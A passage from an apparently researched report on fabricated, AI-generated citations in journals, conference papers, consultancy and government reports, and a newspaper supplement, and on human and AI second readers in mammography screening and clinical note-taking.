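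Measuring how often referees catch fabricated references would require the original manuscripts, the referees' reports and the journal's decisions, including rejections. Journals rarely publish all of these. But the persistence figure shows that when a paper with a fabricated reference gets published, the reference usually stays in.

Journal prestige offers limited protection against fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues sorted the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by scientific impact. The top group had a markedly lower rate of fabricated references and the bottom group a markedly higher one, but the groups in between ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend. The top group's low rate may reflect more careful authors rather than better checking.

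### The Lancet audit of biomedical papers

A second large audit found far fewer fabrications. *Fabricated citations* (Topaz, Roguin and Gupta, 2026), a letter to *The Lancet*, reported 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of the 2.5 million open-access papers that PubMed Central added between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. The share of papers with at least one fabricated reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

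Of the 125.6 million references in these papers, 97.1 million (77%) carried a PubMed number. The researchers retrieved the record for each number and compared it with the reference. They used software and a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to exclude mismatches caused by formatting slips such as shortened titles. They then searched for the remaining works in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar, and classified a reference as fabricated only if none of the four had it.

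Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. They checked about 39 references per paper, so roughly 0.013% of the checked references were fabricated. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 is about 20 times higher, at 0.27%.

Much of the gap probably comes from the PubMed numbers. An invented paper has no such number, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if it carried another work's number. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) suggested that publishers' or PubMed Central's software often attaches these numbers by mistake when it links a reference to the nearest match. Fabricated references that were given no number would be among the 23% that the audit left out.

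The strict filters also lower the count. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries, and the results suggest that 91% of the references classified as fabricated were in fact fabricated. Nobody measured how many fabrications the system missed, so its total is best treated as a minimum. Zhao and colleagues' estimate could be too high or too low, depending on the baseline. In both audits the sharpest rise came in mid-2024, so the trend is more certain than how common fabricated references are.

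Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that the Lancet analysis was "simplistic". His main objection was that it counted all fabricated references equally, although some matter much more. Resnik and Hosseini had drawn this distinction two months earlier in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (2026). Most references give credit or background and do not affect a paper's results. In a review article, however, the cited papers are the data. If a review says that five of 100 studies reported a side effect of a drug, and those five studies do not exist, the finding is false. Resnik and Hosseini argue that such a case can meet the US government's definition of research misconduct if the author used AI and did not check its output.

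This objection affects how much harm the 4,046 references represent, but not the trend. Topaz told Retraction Watch that 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabrications, many of them probably honest mistakes. But his team found that review articles, where references are most likely to serve as data, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers.

Hosseini also said that a bigger problem is AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete without being wholly invented. Citing real sources wrongly was common before chatbots. Resnik and Hosseini mention a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier results) that found inaccuracies in almost 17% of the statements medical papers attribute to their sources. In about half of these, the source did not support the claim at all. That is roughly 30 times Zhao and colleagues' rate for fabricated references in PubMed Central.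 Neither audit looked for such errors.

### How a detector can mislead

*Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) shows how badly an automatic audit can go wrong. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about AI could not be traced. After a reader asked how this figure fitted with others in the paper, İlter rechecked the 50 papers and published a correction in November, reporting that only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) appeared to be fabricated.

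Most of the error came from extracting references from PDF files. The extraction software often dropped the space after a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give a paper. The program then read the DOI and the words after it as one identifier, which matched no paper. Pieces of tables and captions also ended up in the list as references to unknown works. For the correction, İlter used the papers' source files, where the references are intact.

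The first version flagged 939 citations as phantoms, but none was a fabrication. In the recheck, 652 proved to be real works that software could verify automatically, and 208 did not match any reference in the papers. The first version also missed all 13 fabrications in the 50 papers. Nine were in the 16 papers from which it extracted no citations, and the other four were in a paper it did process.

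False alarms are a serious problem whenever fabrications are rare. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 references, of which 14 are fabricated, and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. It will produce about 100 false alarms, so even if it finds all 14 fabrications, nearly nine in ten of its flags will be wrong. An audit that counted every flag as a fabrication without checking it would report a fabrication rate of 1.1% instead of 0.14%.

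Zhao and colleagues also extracted some references from PDFs, including those for about 39% of arXiv submissions. They subtracted the baseline, which İlter's first version did not do. This removes errors that occur at a constant rate from their estimate, but not errors that grow over time.

The fabrications that İlter eventually found were hard to detect automatically. Nine of the 13 combined details of real publications into a reference to one that does not exist. One survey cited Self-Refine, a real paper from 2023, with its correct arXiv number but with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. Anyone who looked up the number would have found a real paper and might have accepted the citation. An automated comparison of authors' names flagged only two of the nine.

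The corrected rate is uncertain. Eleven of the 13 fabrications were in two papers, so a different sample of 50 could easily have given a much higher or lower figure. No second person checked the verdicts, which İlter prepared with an AI assistant and then reviewed.

Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, hand-checked 828 references in computing education papers because the listed authors did not seem to match the official records. The most common cause, with 229 cases, was an error in the digital library's data when the printed paper was correct. At one of the conferences they studied, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, they confirmed three fabricated references in papers from 2025 and 17 in papers from 2026.

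### Conference papers checked by hand

In computer science, where conferences are often the main place to publish, several audits used software to flag references and people to check them. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from the 2024 and 2025 meetings of three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. Their software flagged at least one reference in 2,950 papers. They checked each paper's flagged references by hand until they found a fabrication or had checked them all. They confirmed fabrications in 20 papers from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). EMNLP 2025 had the highest rate, at 3.7% (154 papers).

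About 5% of papers in which the software flagged one reference contained a fabrication, compared with 77% of those in which it flagged four or more. Extraction errors rarely occur several times in the same paper, so several flags are a good reason to look closely.

The company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and had people verify the results. It found 100 fabricated references in 53 papers, although three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 66 of the references as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details.

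Ansari argues that references like these get through because they look plausible, with suitable titles, familiar names and sometimes working links. That may explain why the mixtures were missed, but some of the others were obviously fake. One listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another as "Firstname Lastname and Others". Referees who miss a placeholder like that probably haven't read the reference list.

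Like the journal figures, these conference figures cover only accepted papers, so they leave out fabrications that led to a rejection. Sakai and colleagues looked for signs that review filters out such papers, using submissions that authors had agreed to make public. In the review round for EMNLP 2025, 24.3% of these submissions had at least one flagged reference, compared with 18.8% of the papers the conference published. Review may have removed some papers with fabricated references, but fewer than a fifth of the submissions were public, most flagged papers contained no fabrication, and referees may have rejected the papers for other faults.

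Referees also let false references through before chatbots were common. Xu and colleagues checked 56,381 papers from eight computer science conferences and found that, in each year from 2020 to 2024, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers had at least one reference that was untraceable or had a seriously wrong title. This rose to 1.61% in 2025. Sixteen people needed about a month to check the 2,530 references that software had flagged, which helps explain why unpaid referees don't do this for every paper.

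### How invented papers enter scholarly databases

Finding a reference in Google Scholar doesn't prove that the paper exists. Google Scholar lists some works only because other papers cite them, so an invented paper can get its own entry once somebody cites it. Sakai and colleagues found an entry for *Distraction-based attack prompts*, supposedly from ACL 2024. The conference never published it and they could find no trace of it elsewhere, but at least two real papers cite it.

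Later authors can pick up such entries without using AI. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 72.6% of respondents said they mostly get their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. Errors in real references spread in a similar way. Sixteen papers in their sample cited a well-known 2020 paper, *AugMix*, under the same wrong title, possibly because a conference website's citation button supplied it.

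Ansari traced one of the fabricated NeurIPS references to an earlier preprint by other researchers, who removed it from later versions. Ansari suspects that a language model learned the reference from the preprint and repeated it, but the NeurIPS authors could also have copied it themselves. A fabricated reference therefore does not prove that a paper's authors used a chatbot.

Fabricated references also weaken the audits when other papers repeat them. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference if Google Scholar showed several papers citing a work with the same title, so an invented title counted as real once enough papers had cited it. They separately tracked entries that appear in Google Scholar only as citations, and found that references to them had increased steeply since 2024 in all four archives.

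In medicine, fabricated references may affect patient care. According to the University of Eastern Finland, where one of Topaz's co-authors works, other articles have already cited some of the fabricated works, which also appear in systematic reviews that inform treatment. Topaz and colleagues want indexing services to attach warnings to affected records, much as Westlaw and Lexis now do for court decisions that discuss invented cases.

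### Screening, bans and corrections

Conferences have begun to screen references automatically. ACL's 2026 conference provides the best evidence so far that such screening finds errors referees miss. Referees spotted many non-existent references during review, and the organisers rejected those submissions. The organisers then automatically checked the final versions of accepted papers and had senior researchers confirm every flag. They found more than 100 papers that cited non-existent works, and rejected those too.

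ACL's case almost lets us calculate a catch rate for referees, because it includes both errors they caught and errors they missed. But the organisers said only that "many" papers were caught, without giving a number. If referees had caught 100, their catch rate would be at most about 50%, and if they had caught 25, at most about 20%. The case also suggests that a rule alone is not enough. ACL required authors to verify their references and was already rejecting papers that broke the rule, yet more than 100 still got as far as acceptance.

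Other conferences are checking references earlier in the process. ICLR, another large AI conference, treats fabricated references as an ethics violation and rejects papers that contain them without further review. Fortune (2026) reported that ICLR had hired GPTZero to check submissions. GPTZero also announced that it would screen every reference in every paper submitted to EMNLP 2026. Senior committee members would check the flagged references, and authors with an unverifiable reference could lose the right to submit that year and the next.

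The automatic part of an audit is cheap. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, 2026) reported a scan of one conference that cost about four cents a paper. People still have to check the results, since each of the five tools tested in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) wrongly flagged more than a quarter of the real references. Rejecting papers on a flag alone would punish many authors who had done nothing wrong.

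arXiv chose a heavier penalty. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. 404 Media quotes him as giving fabricated references as an example, along with leftover remarks from the chatbot. After the ban, the authors must get papers accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before posting them on arXiv. According to The Next Web, a moderator has to find the evidence and a section chair has to confirm it.

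arXiv's one-year ban is a serious penalty in fields where nearly everyone posts preprints, but its effect also depends on the chance of being caught. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), research integrity experts welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale. Moderators who do not routinely look up references will miss most fabrications. Requiring banned authors to go through peer review afterwards leaves the checking to referees, who mostly do not look up references either.

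Nobody has yet shown that the ban reduces fabrication. Zhao and colleagues' data end nine months before the announcement. Researchers could repeat their audit on papers from before and after May 2026 and see whether the fabrication rate fell more on arXiv than on bioRxiv or SSRN.

Journals have been slower to act. Topaz and colleagues found that publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers by February 2026, although in many cases nobody may have told them about the problem. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it returns manuscripts to their authors if they contain doubtful references, and usually rejects those with more than a small proportion of them. PLOS, another publisher, was still exploring ways to screen all its submissions.

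Editors and researchers also disagree about what should happen to papers already in print. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, two former editors of medical journals, argue in a commentary published with the Lancet audit that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference, partly because this would make other authors more careful. David Resnik, Hosseini's co-author, would base the decision on how much the results depend on the reference. Topaz agrees, and thinks a correction is more proportionate when one or two fabrications are incidental to the findings.

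Retracting every paper with a fabricated reference would be simpler to administer and would punish carelessness more severely. But it would also remove sound research from use because of a reference that its results never depended on. Authors would have little reason to fear retraction unless journals started looking up references, and journals that did so could correct most of the errors before publication.

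## Case reports from government departments, consultancies and newsrooms

Much professional work reaches the public before any opposing lawyer or referee has read it. A consultancy delivers a report to its client, a ministry posts a policy on its website, and a newspaper prints a supplement it bought from another company. These organisations may review the text internally, but outsiders rarely learn how, and no court or professional body routinely punishes a false reference. Most of what is known comes from errors that outsiders noticed after publication.

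### Two Deloitte reports

In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a 237-page report on automated penalties in the welfare system, which it had paid the consultancy Deloitte A$440,000 to write. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at Sydney University, noticed that the report credited Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor there, with a book he had never heard of on a subject outside her field. Newsday (2025) reported that he went on to find up to 20 errors, including references to nonexistent research and an invented quotation from a federal judge. Rudge considered the quotation the more serious problem, because the report was in effect an audit of whether the department was obeying the law.

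The *Australian Financial Review* reported the errors in Deloitte's report in late August, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025). In a corrected version published in early October, Deloitte disclosed that it had used Azure OpenAI, a generative AI service. The firm agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee, though one senator said it should refund the whole fee.

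Deloitte had also written a 526-page report on health care staffing for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which paid nearly $1.6 million for it. The province released the report in May 2025. Six months later *The Independent*, a local news outlet, found that the report cited invented papers and credited real researchers with work they had not done. Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing professor, was listed as an author of one nonexistent paper and had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, quotes Deloitte Canada's reply that it had used AI only to support "a small number of research citations".

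In both cases Deloitte said the corrections did not affect its findings. That may be true if the consultants reached their conclusions from other evidence and added the references afterwards. But the references would still have made the conclusions look better supported than they were, and Rudge called his colleagues' names "tokens of legitimacy". The defence is weaker in the Newfoundland case, because *The Independent* found that Deloitte had drawn on invented papers for its cost-effectiveness analysis. The cited papers served as data, as they do in a review article, so someone would have to redo the analysis without them to know whether the conclusions hold.

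The two governments could have checked the references before publishing. Looking up 200 references at five minutes each would take about 17 hours, which would cost little compared with a fee of A$440,000. But a department that has paid for a report and wants to act on it gains little by discrediting it, and may assume the fee covered checking. Departments could give the consultancy a stronger reason to check by withholding the last instalment until someone has looked up the references. In Australia, the department recovered that instalment only after an outsider had checked them.

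### KPMG's report on AI

In October 2025, KPMG, another large accounting and consulting firm, published a report on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision). The report summarised the firm's annual study of customer experience and described AI use at well-known organisations. GPTZero, which also screens conference papers for fabricated references, investigated the report, and the *Financial Times* verified its findings. Constantin (2026) writes in *KPMG pulled its AI report* that the bank UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the newspaper that the descriptions of their AI use were wrong. KPMG withdrew the report in June 2026 and began an investigation.

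Only five of the report's 45 citations pointed accurately to real sources, according to Engadget's *A report on the benefits of AI*. City AM's *KPMG report on AI found riddled with AI hallucinations* reports that 40 of the titles were fake. The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies* describes most of the citations as loose paraphrases and suggests that careless use of AI search caused them. Some of the 40 may therefore refer to real documents under garbled names. GPTZero sells detection software and benefits from publicity about such errors, so the newspaper's separate check is important.

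The false case studies were harder to check than the citations. No index shows whether Swiss Federal Railways uses a particular AI agent, so a checker has to ask the railway. People at the organisations described could have recognised the mistakes at once, yet the report stayed online for about eight months. They may never have read it, or may have seen no harm in their organisation looking more technically advanced than it was.

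GPTZero's chief executive, Edward Tian, told reporters that faulty reports from the largest accounting firms "poison the well of information", according to International Accounting Bulletin's *KPMG drops AI report after false case studies exposed*. He worries that people and AI systems treat these firms as reliable sources and repeat what they publish. Invented papers spread through Google Scholar in a similar way, but a false claim about a company's software is harder to trace because later writers may repeat it without citing KPMG.

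### How audits differ from advisory reports

Deloitte and KPMG are two of the Big Four accounting firms, which also audit most large companies. Outsiders check those audits much more closely than they check advisory work. Listed companies must have their accounts audited, the auditor signs an opinion based on published standards, and a regulator inspects a sample of finished audits even if nobody has complained. That regulator is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the United States and the Financial Reporting Council (FRC) in Britain. Their inspectors read the auditor's working papers and judge whether the evidence supports the opinion.

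Audit inspections produce failure rates, which advisory work lacks. The PCAOB reported in 2025 that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed in 2024. At the Big Four the figure was 20%. Inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rates probably overstate how often ordinary audits fall short. Clients and investors can still compare the rates from year to year, whereas the public learns about faulty advisory reports only from scandals.

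In June 2025 the FRC warned that the Big Four were failing to monitor how AI and other automated tools affected audit quality, as Paoli notes. A firm may test a tool carefully before approving it and still not know whether auditors who use it miss more errors. The FRC also published guidance that month on documenting the use of AI in audits.

In the United States, PCAOB staff reported in July 2024 that firms were using generative AI mainly for administration and research, and that the firms said their staff remained responsible for the results. That year the board also adopted rules on using technology to analyse electronic data, which apply to audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The rules cover how auditors test data and evaluate its reliability, but do not set a separate standard for reviewing text written by a chatbot.

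Audit inspectors might not have caught the errors in the Deloitte and KPMG reports, because audits rely on invoices, contracts and bank records and contain few academic references. But auditors know that an inspector may later ask for the evidence behind any important judgement, while consultants writing an advisory report usually don't expect this.

### The MAHA report and South Africa's AI policy

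In May 2025 the White House released a report on children's health by the Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) Commission, chaired by Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited studies did not exist. Its reporters had contacted listed authors, including the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she had not written the paper that the report attributed to her.

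According to *Community Health Grants Spared For Now* (Vohnoutka, 2026), *The Washington Post* found at least 21 dead links among the report's 522 footnotes. Dead links are weak evidence of fabrication, because real pages move or disappear. Some of the web addresses contained a marker that ChatGPT attaches to its references, which is better evidence of AI use. The White House attributed the errors to formatting and replaced the report with a corrected version. The health department said the substance had not changed.

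Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026), a strongly critical commentary, discusses another of Kennedy's reports, sent to Congress in June 2025 to justify changes to COVID vaccine recommendations. According to the commentary, some of the studies cited in that report were real, but their findings differed from what the department claimed. Reporters find this kind of error harder to expose than an invented study.

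*Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists South Africa's AI policy among five cases in which AI-generated text or citations got into official or quasi-official documents. Officials writing rules for AI presumably knew that it could invent sources, so a lack of awareness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### A court examines the health department's sources

A lawsuit subjected another set of American government documents to a more demanding check. Congress set aside $101 million in 2026 for programmes that reduce teenage pregnancy. Three-quarters of the grant money must go to repeating programmes already "proven effective through rigorous evaluation", and the rest to testing new approaches. On 23 June 2026 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published two notices requiring applicants to include abstinence education and "body literacy", which it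 defined as the ability to understand how a healthy body functions. Three days later it terminated nearly all the existing grants.

Two counties, a Planned Parenthood affiliate and a sex education organisation sued. Their lawyers' legal assistant looked up all seven articles cited in the notices on 4 July, 11 days after publication. A declaration attached to Hennepin County's *Plaintiffs Motion for Stay* (2026) describes her method:

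1. She pasted each reference into Google and found exact matches for two of the seven.
2. For the other five, she checked the journal issue or online archive where each article should have appeared, and found none of them.
3. She then searched the authors' websites, CVs and publication lists for similar titles.

Two of the articles did not turn up anywhere. The citation for one gave pages 1 to 8 of a journal issue whose printed articles start at page 388. The other three resembled real articles in different journals, but the plaintiffs argued that at least two of those did not support the department's claims. For example, HHS had cited one as a study of adolescents, but the real article was about adults aged 18 to 39. The assistant had experience of checking citations, but most of this work required no medical knowledge.

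In his 19 August ruling, the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026), Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the notices cited studies that "appear either not to exist or not to support" the department's claims, which he called "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He relied on the plaintiffs' declaration and did not decide whether anyone at HHS had used AI. The government had not answered the accusation. In its *Defendants Response to Motion for Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (2026), HHS argued that a full discussion of the merits was "not possible in this emergency posture".

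The false citations were only a small part of the case, and Cooper would probably have ruled the same way if all seven articles had been real. He found the policy likely "arbitrary and capricious", the legal standard for government decisions that lack a reasonable basis or explanation. Besides the citations, he objected that HHS had banned content that "normalizes" teenage sex without defining the term, had offered no evidence for requiring abstinence education everywhere, and had not explained why it was abandoning its earlier approach.

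#### What the judge blocked

*Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) barred HHS from implementing its 2026 policy for the programme until Cooper makes a final ruling. According to the accompanying opinion, the order covers the two funding notices. HHS can still award the money, for instance by reissuing the notices under its earlier guidelines.

Cooper did not block the terminations of existing grants, because it was unclear whether he or the Court of Federal Claims had the power to reinstate them. The counties and the Planned Parenthood affiliate did not get their terminated grants back, although the headline of Vohnoutka's article says the grants were "spared for now". They gained a chance to compete for new money under different rules. The ruling is also preliminary, and Cooper noted that he had reached it quickly and without the department's full record.

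#### What changes when a document reaches court

The plaintiffs had a strong interest in finding errors because they were losing their funding, much as Avianca stood to lose a motion. Going to court let them present the results of a citation check to a judge who could stop the policy. Rudge could only alert the press and hope that the Australian department would act.

Courts also limit how an agency can repair its work, because judges assess a decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time. At the hearing, the government's lawyer said that not all the programming had to cover abstinence or body literacy. Cooper gave this no weight because the notices contradicted it. By the same principle, HHS could not save the notices by finding real studies during the lawsuit. It would have to make a new decision and explain it. Deloitte, by contrast, was able to keep its recommendations after replacing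 its references.

Many government documents will never get this scrutiny. A plaintiff has to show that they were harmed by a final decision with legal consequences. HHS argued that its notices were not final and had not injured the plaintiffs. If Cooper had accepted either argument, he would have had no reason to consider the studies in the notices. The MAHA report awarded no money and imposed no duties, so a lawsuit over its footnotes would probably have failed on these grounds.

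The ruling also did not penalise whoever wrote the notices. Lawyers face fines for fabricated citations because they are responsible for the court papers they sign, a duty that officials drafting a funding notice do not have. The department suffers delay and embarrassment, but these may not affect the person who failed to check.

### The summer reading list

On 18 May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a 64-page summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Ten of them, attributed to well-known writers such as Isabel Allende and Andy Weir, did not exist. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* had published the same list. Readers posted pictures of it on social media, and by 20 May the news site 404 Media had traced it to Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer. He admitted using AI and not checking the results.

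Buscaglia had written the material for King Features, a Hearst-owned company that sells ready-made content to newspapers. The *Sun-Times* published the supplement without having its own editors review it, and did not tell readers that another company had produced it. Newspapers buy such content partly to avoid the cost of producing it, and editing it again would use up some of the saving. An editor at the paper could have caught the error without knowing much about books, by searching for almost any of the first few titles.

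Readers therefore could not tell from the newspaper's name on the supplement whether the newsroom had checked it. King Features stopped working with Buscaglia, and the *Sun-Times* removed the supplement from its digital edition and said it would not charge subscribers for it. Neither step shows how many errors earlier supplements contained.

### Who happened to notice

The people who found these errors had little in common, and most had no formal role in checking the work.

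| Work | Approximate time to discovery | Who found the errors | What gave them away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte, Australia | Under two months | A legal academic | A colleague's supposed book on an unlikely subject |
| Deloitte, Newfoundland and Labrador | Six months | Local journalists | Papers that the named researchers had not written |
| KPMG | Eight months | A company that sells AI detection software | Citations that did not match real sources |
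| MAHA report | One week | Journalists | Missing studies and denials by supposed authors |
| HHS grant notices | 11 days | The plaintiffs' legal assistant | Journal issues that did not contain the articles |
| Summer reading list | Two days | Newspaper readers | Unfamiliar books by famous authors |

Errors took longest to surface in consultancy reports, and surfaced fastest in a list that thousands of people could judge, a prominent political report and a policy that threatened its readers' funding. This fits the idea that errors surface sooner when more readers can recognise them or stand to gain from finding them, but six cases that differ in many other ways are too few to test it.

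Like court records, the six cases include only errors that someone both recognised and made public. Suppose each knowledgeable reader has a 5% chance of doing so. The chance that at least one reader exposes an error is then over 99% if a hundred of them read the report, but only about 23% if five do. Reports on obscure subjects will therefore seem more reliable than they are. Journalists also have more reason to pursue a mistake by Deloitte or the White House than one by a small consultancy.

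Whether someone recognises a fabrication also depends partly on luck. Rudge knew Crawford's work, so an invented book under her name stood out. If the report had credited it to an obscure foreign scholar, he might have missed it and never looked for the other errors.

Researchers could get a better estimate by taking a random sample of published government and consultancy reports and looking up every reference, as they have done for scientific papers. They would also need to read some of the sources to see whether they support the claims. This would still miss the advice that consultancies give to private clients, which usually stays confidential, leaving the client as the only outside checker. Rudge and *The Independent* could examine Deloitte's work only because two governments had put it online.

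## Trials and field studies of second readers in medicine

Breast cancer screening programmes, unlike the governments and consultancies that publish reports, can count many of the errors their checkers miss, because a cancer that radiologists miss often grows until a doctor diagnoses it.

### Double reading of mammograms

In many screening programmes, two radiologists independently read each woman's mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. If they disagree about calling her back for more tests, another radiologist or a meeting of radiologists decides. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the work as repetitive. Radiologists read hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, and programmes are short of staff.

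An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Counting these cancers lets a programme calculate its sensitivity, which is its catch rate for cancer:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

*Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* covers 257,671 Danish mammograms from 2014 to 2018, with two years of follow-up. The first reader alone found 63.7% of the cancers, while two readers with arbitration found 73.9%. If the second reader had also found 63.7%, and the two readers' misses had been independent, at least one of them would have found 87%. The actual 73.9% is lower partly because some cancers are invisible to both readers, and perhaps also because arbitration wrongly cleared some women whom one reader had flagged.

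Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of misses. Many were too small to see at the time of screening, or had not yet developed. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) cites estimates that radiologists could have spotted 20–30% of them on the earlier mammogram. The measure can also leave out real misses, because a slow-growing cancer that radiologists miss may not be found until the next screening, and the programme then counts it as a success. Citation checks lack even an imperfect measure of this kind, since an invented case that nobody looks up can stay in the record indefinitely.

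### The Swedish trial

MASAI, the largest trial of AI in breast screening, randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10.

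The main results come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and the raw counts come from ecancer.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
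| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

An interim analysis had found that AI support reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, and they did. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference may be due to chance. ecancer's claim that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12% is therefore too strong. The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), but Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as a description of the data.

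The difference in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it came mostly from the 76 additional cancers found at screening in the AI group, which had only 11 fewer interval cancers. If the number of interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm.

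The totals also suggest that double reading missed more cancers than its interval cancers alone. The two groups were almost the same size, so they probably began with similar numbers of cancers, yet over screening and two years of follow-up doctors found 420 in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Much of the difference may be cancers in the double-reading group that were still undetected. If so, the true catch rate of double reading was below 73.8%.

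### Whether radiologists correct a wrong score

The trial shows that a hospital can add AI to an existing check, halve the number of readers for most images, and catch at least as many cancers. It compared two whole arrangements, so it cannot separate the effects of the risk scores and the marks on the images. It also does not show how often radiologists found a cancer that the program had scored as low-risk, or dismissed one because of the score. Laboratory experiments in which researchers deliberately show radiologists wrong AI results test this more directly.

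Norwegian data give an idea of how many cancers depend on the single reader. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* tested an AI system on old mammograms that two radiologists had already read. The AI scored 69 of the 949 cancers found at screening below 10, and 21 of those had been picked out by only one of the two radiologists. Under the Swedish arrangement, a single radiologist would have read all 69. If that radiologist were equally likely to be either of the original two, screening would have missed about ten cancers, or 1% of the total.

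That is a small loss, and the system gave the top score to 122 of 305 interval cancers, whose images the radiologists had cleared. But the Norwegian radiologists had not seen any scores. A radiologist who knows that the program scored an image as low-risk may look at it less carefully, which would make the loss larger.

In another design, radiologists give their opinions before they see the AI's. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus AI did better than the usual two radiologists alone. One radiologist plus AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists, with a ratio of 1.04 according to *Ten Years of Artificial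 Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. Withholding the AI's result until the radiologists have read the mammogram brings this design closer to an independent check, although the people at the consensus meeting still have to recognise when the AI is wrong.

The MASAI results may not apply to other programmes because the radiologists were moderately to highly experienced and the trial used only one type of mammography machine and one AI system, Transpara. Newer software may not find more of the cancers that radiologists miss. In Norwegian data, a later version of Transpara gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1% for the version used in the trial, but the share of interval cancers with that score stayed at about 45%.

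### AI-written notes and the clinician who signs them

AI scribes are programs that draft the medical note from the audio of a consultation. The clinician who saw the patient then edits and signs the draft. Usually nobody else checks the note against what was said.

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined how the province had chosen 20 scribe systems for its health workers. Each vendor had received the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals had assessed the resulting notes. All 20 systems made mistakes. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and nine invented information, such as a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one test. Accuracy counted for 4% of a vendor's score,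 and a presence in Ontario for 30%.

Defenders of the programme replied that the notes were only drafts. Will Falk, a health care consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that "every serious deployment assumes clinician review". Physicians made the same point to the medical publisher JMIR, and one noted that the tests dated from 2024. Both objections have some merit, because a draft is not a finished note and newer systems may be better. But review helps only if clinicians catch the errors, and the audit did not measure whether they do.

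Ontario's doctors had guidelines telling them to review the notes, but they did not have to confirm in the software that they had. The auditor recommended making confirmation mandatory, and the procurement agency agreed to look into it. A confirmation box would remind doctors to review the note and record who accepted it. It might not make them read more carefully, just as signing the *Mata* brief did not make Peter LoDuca check it.

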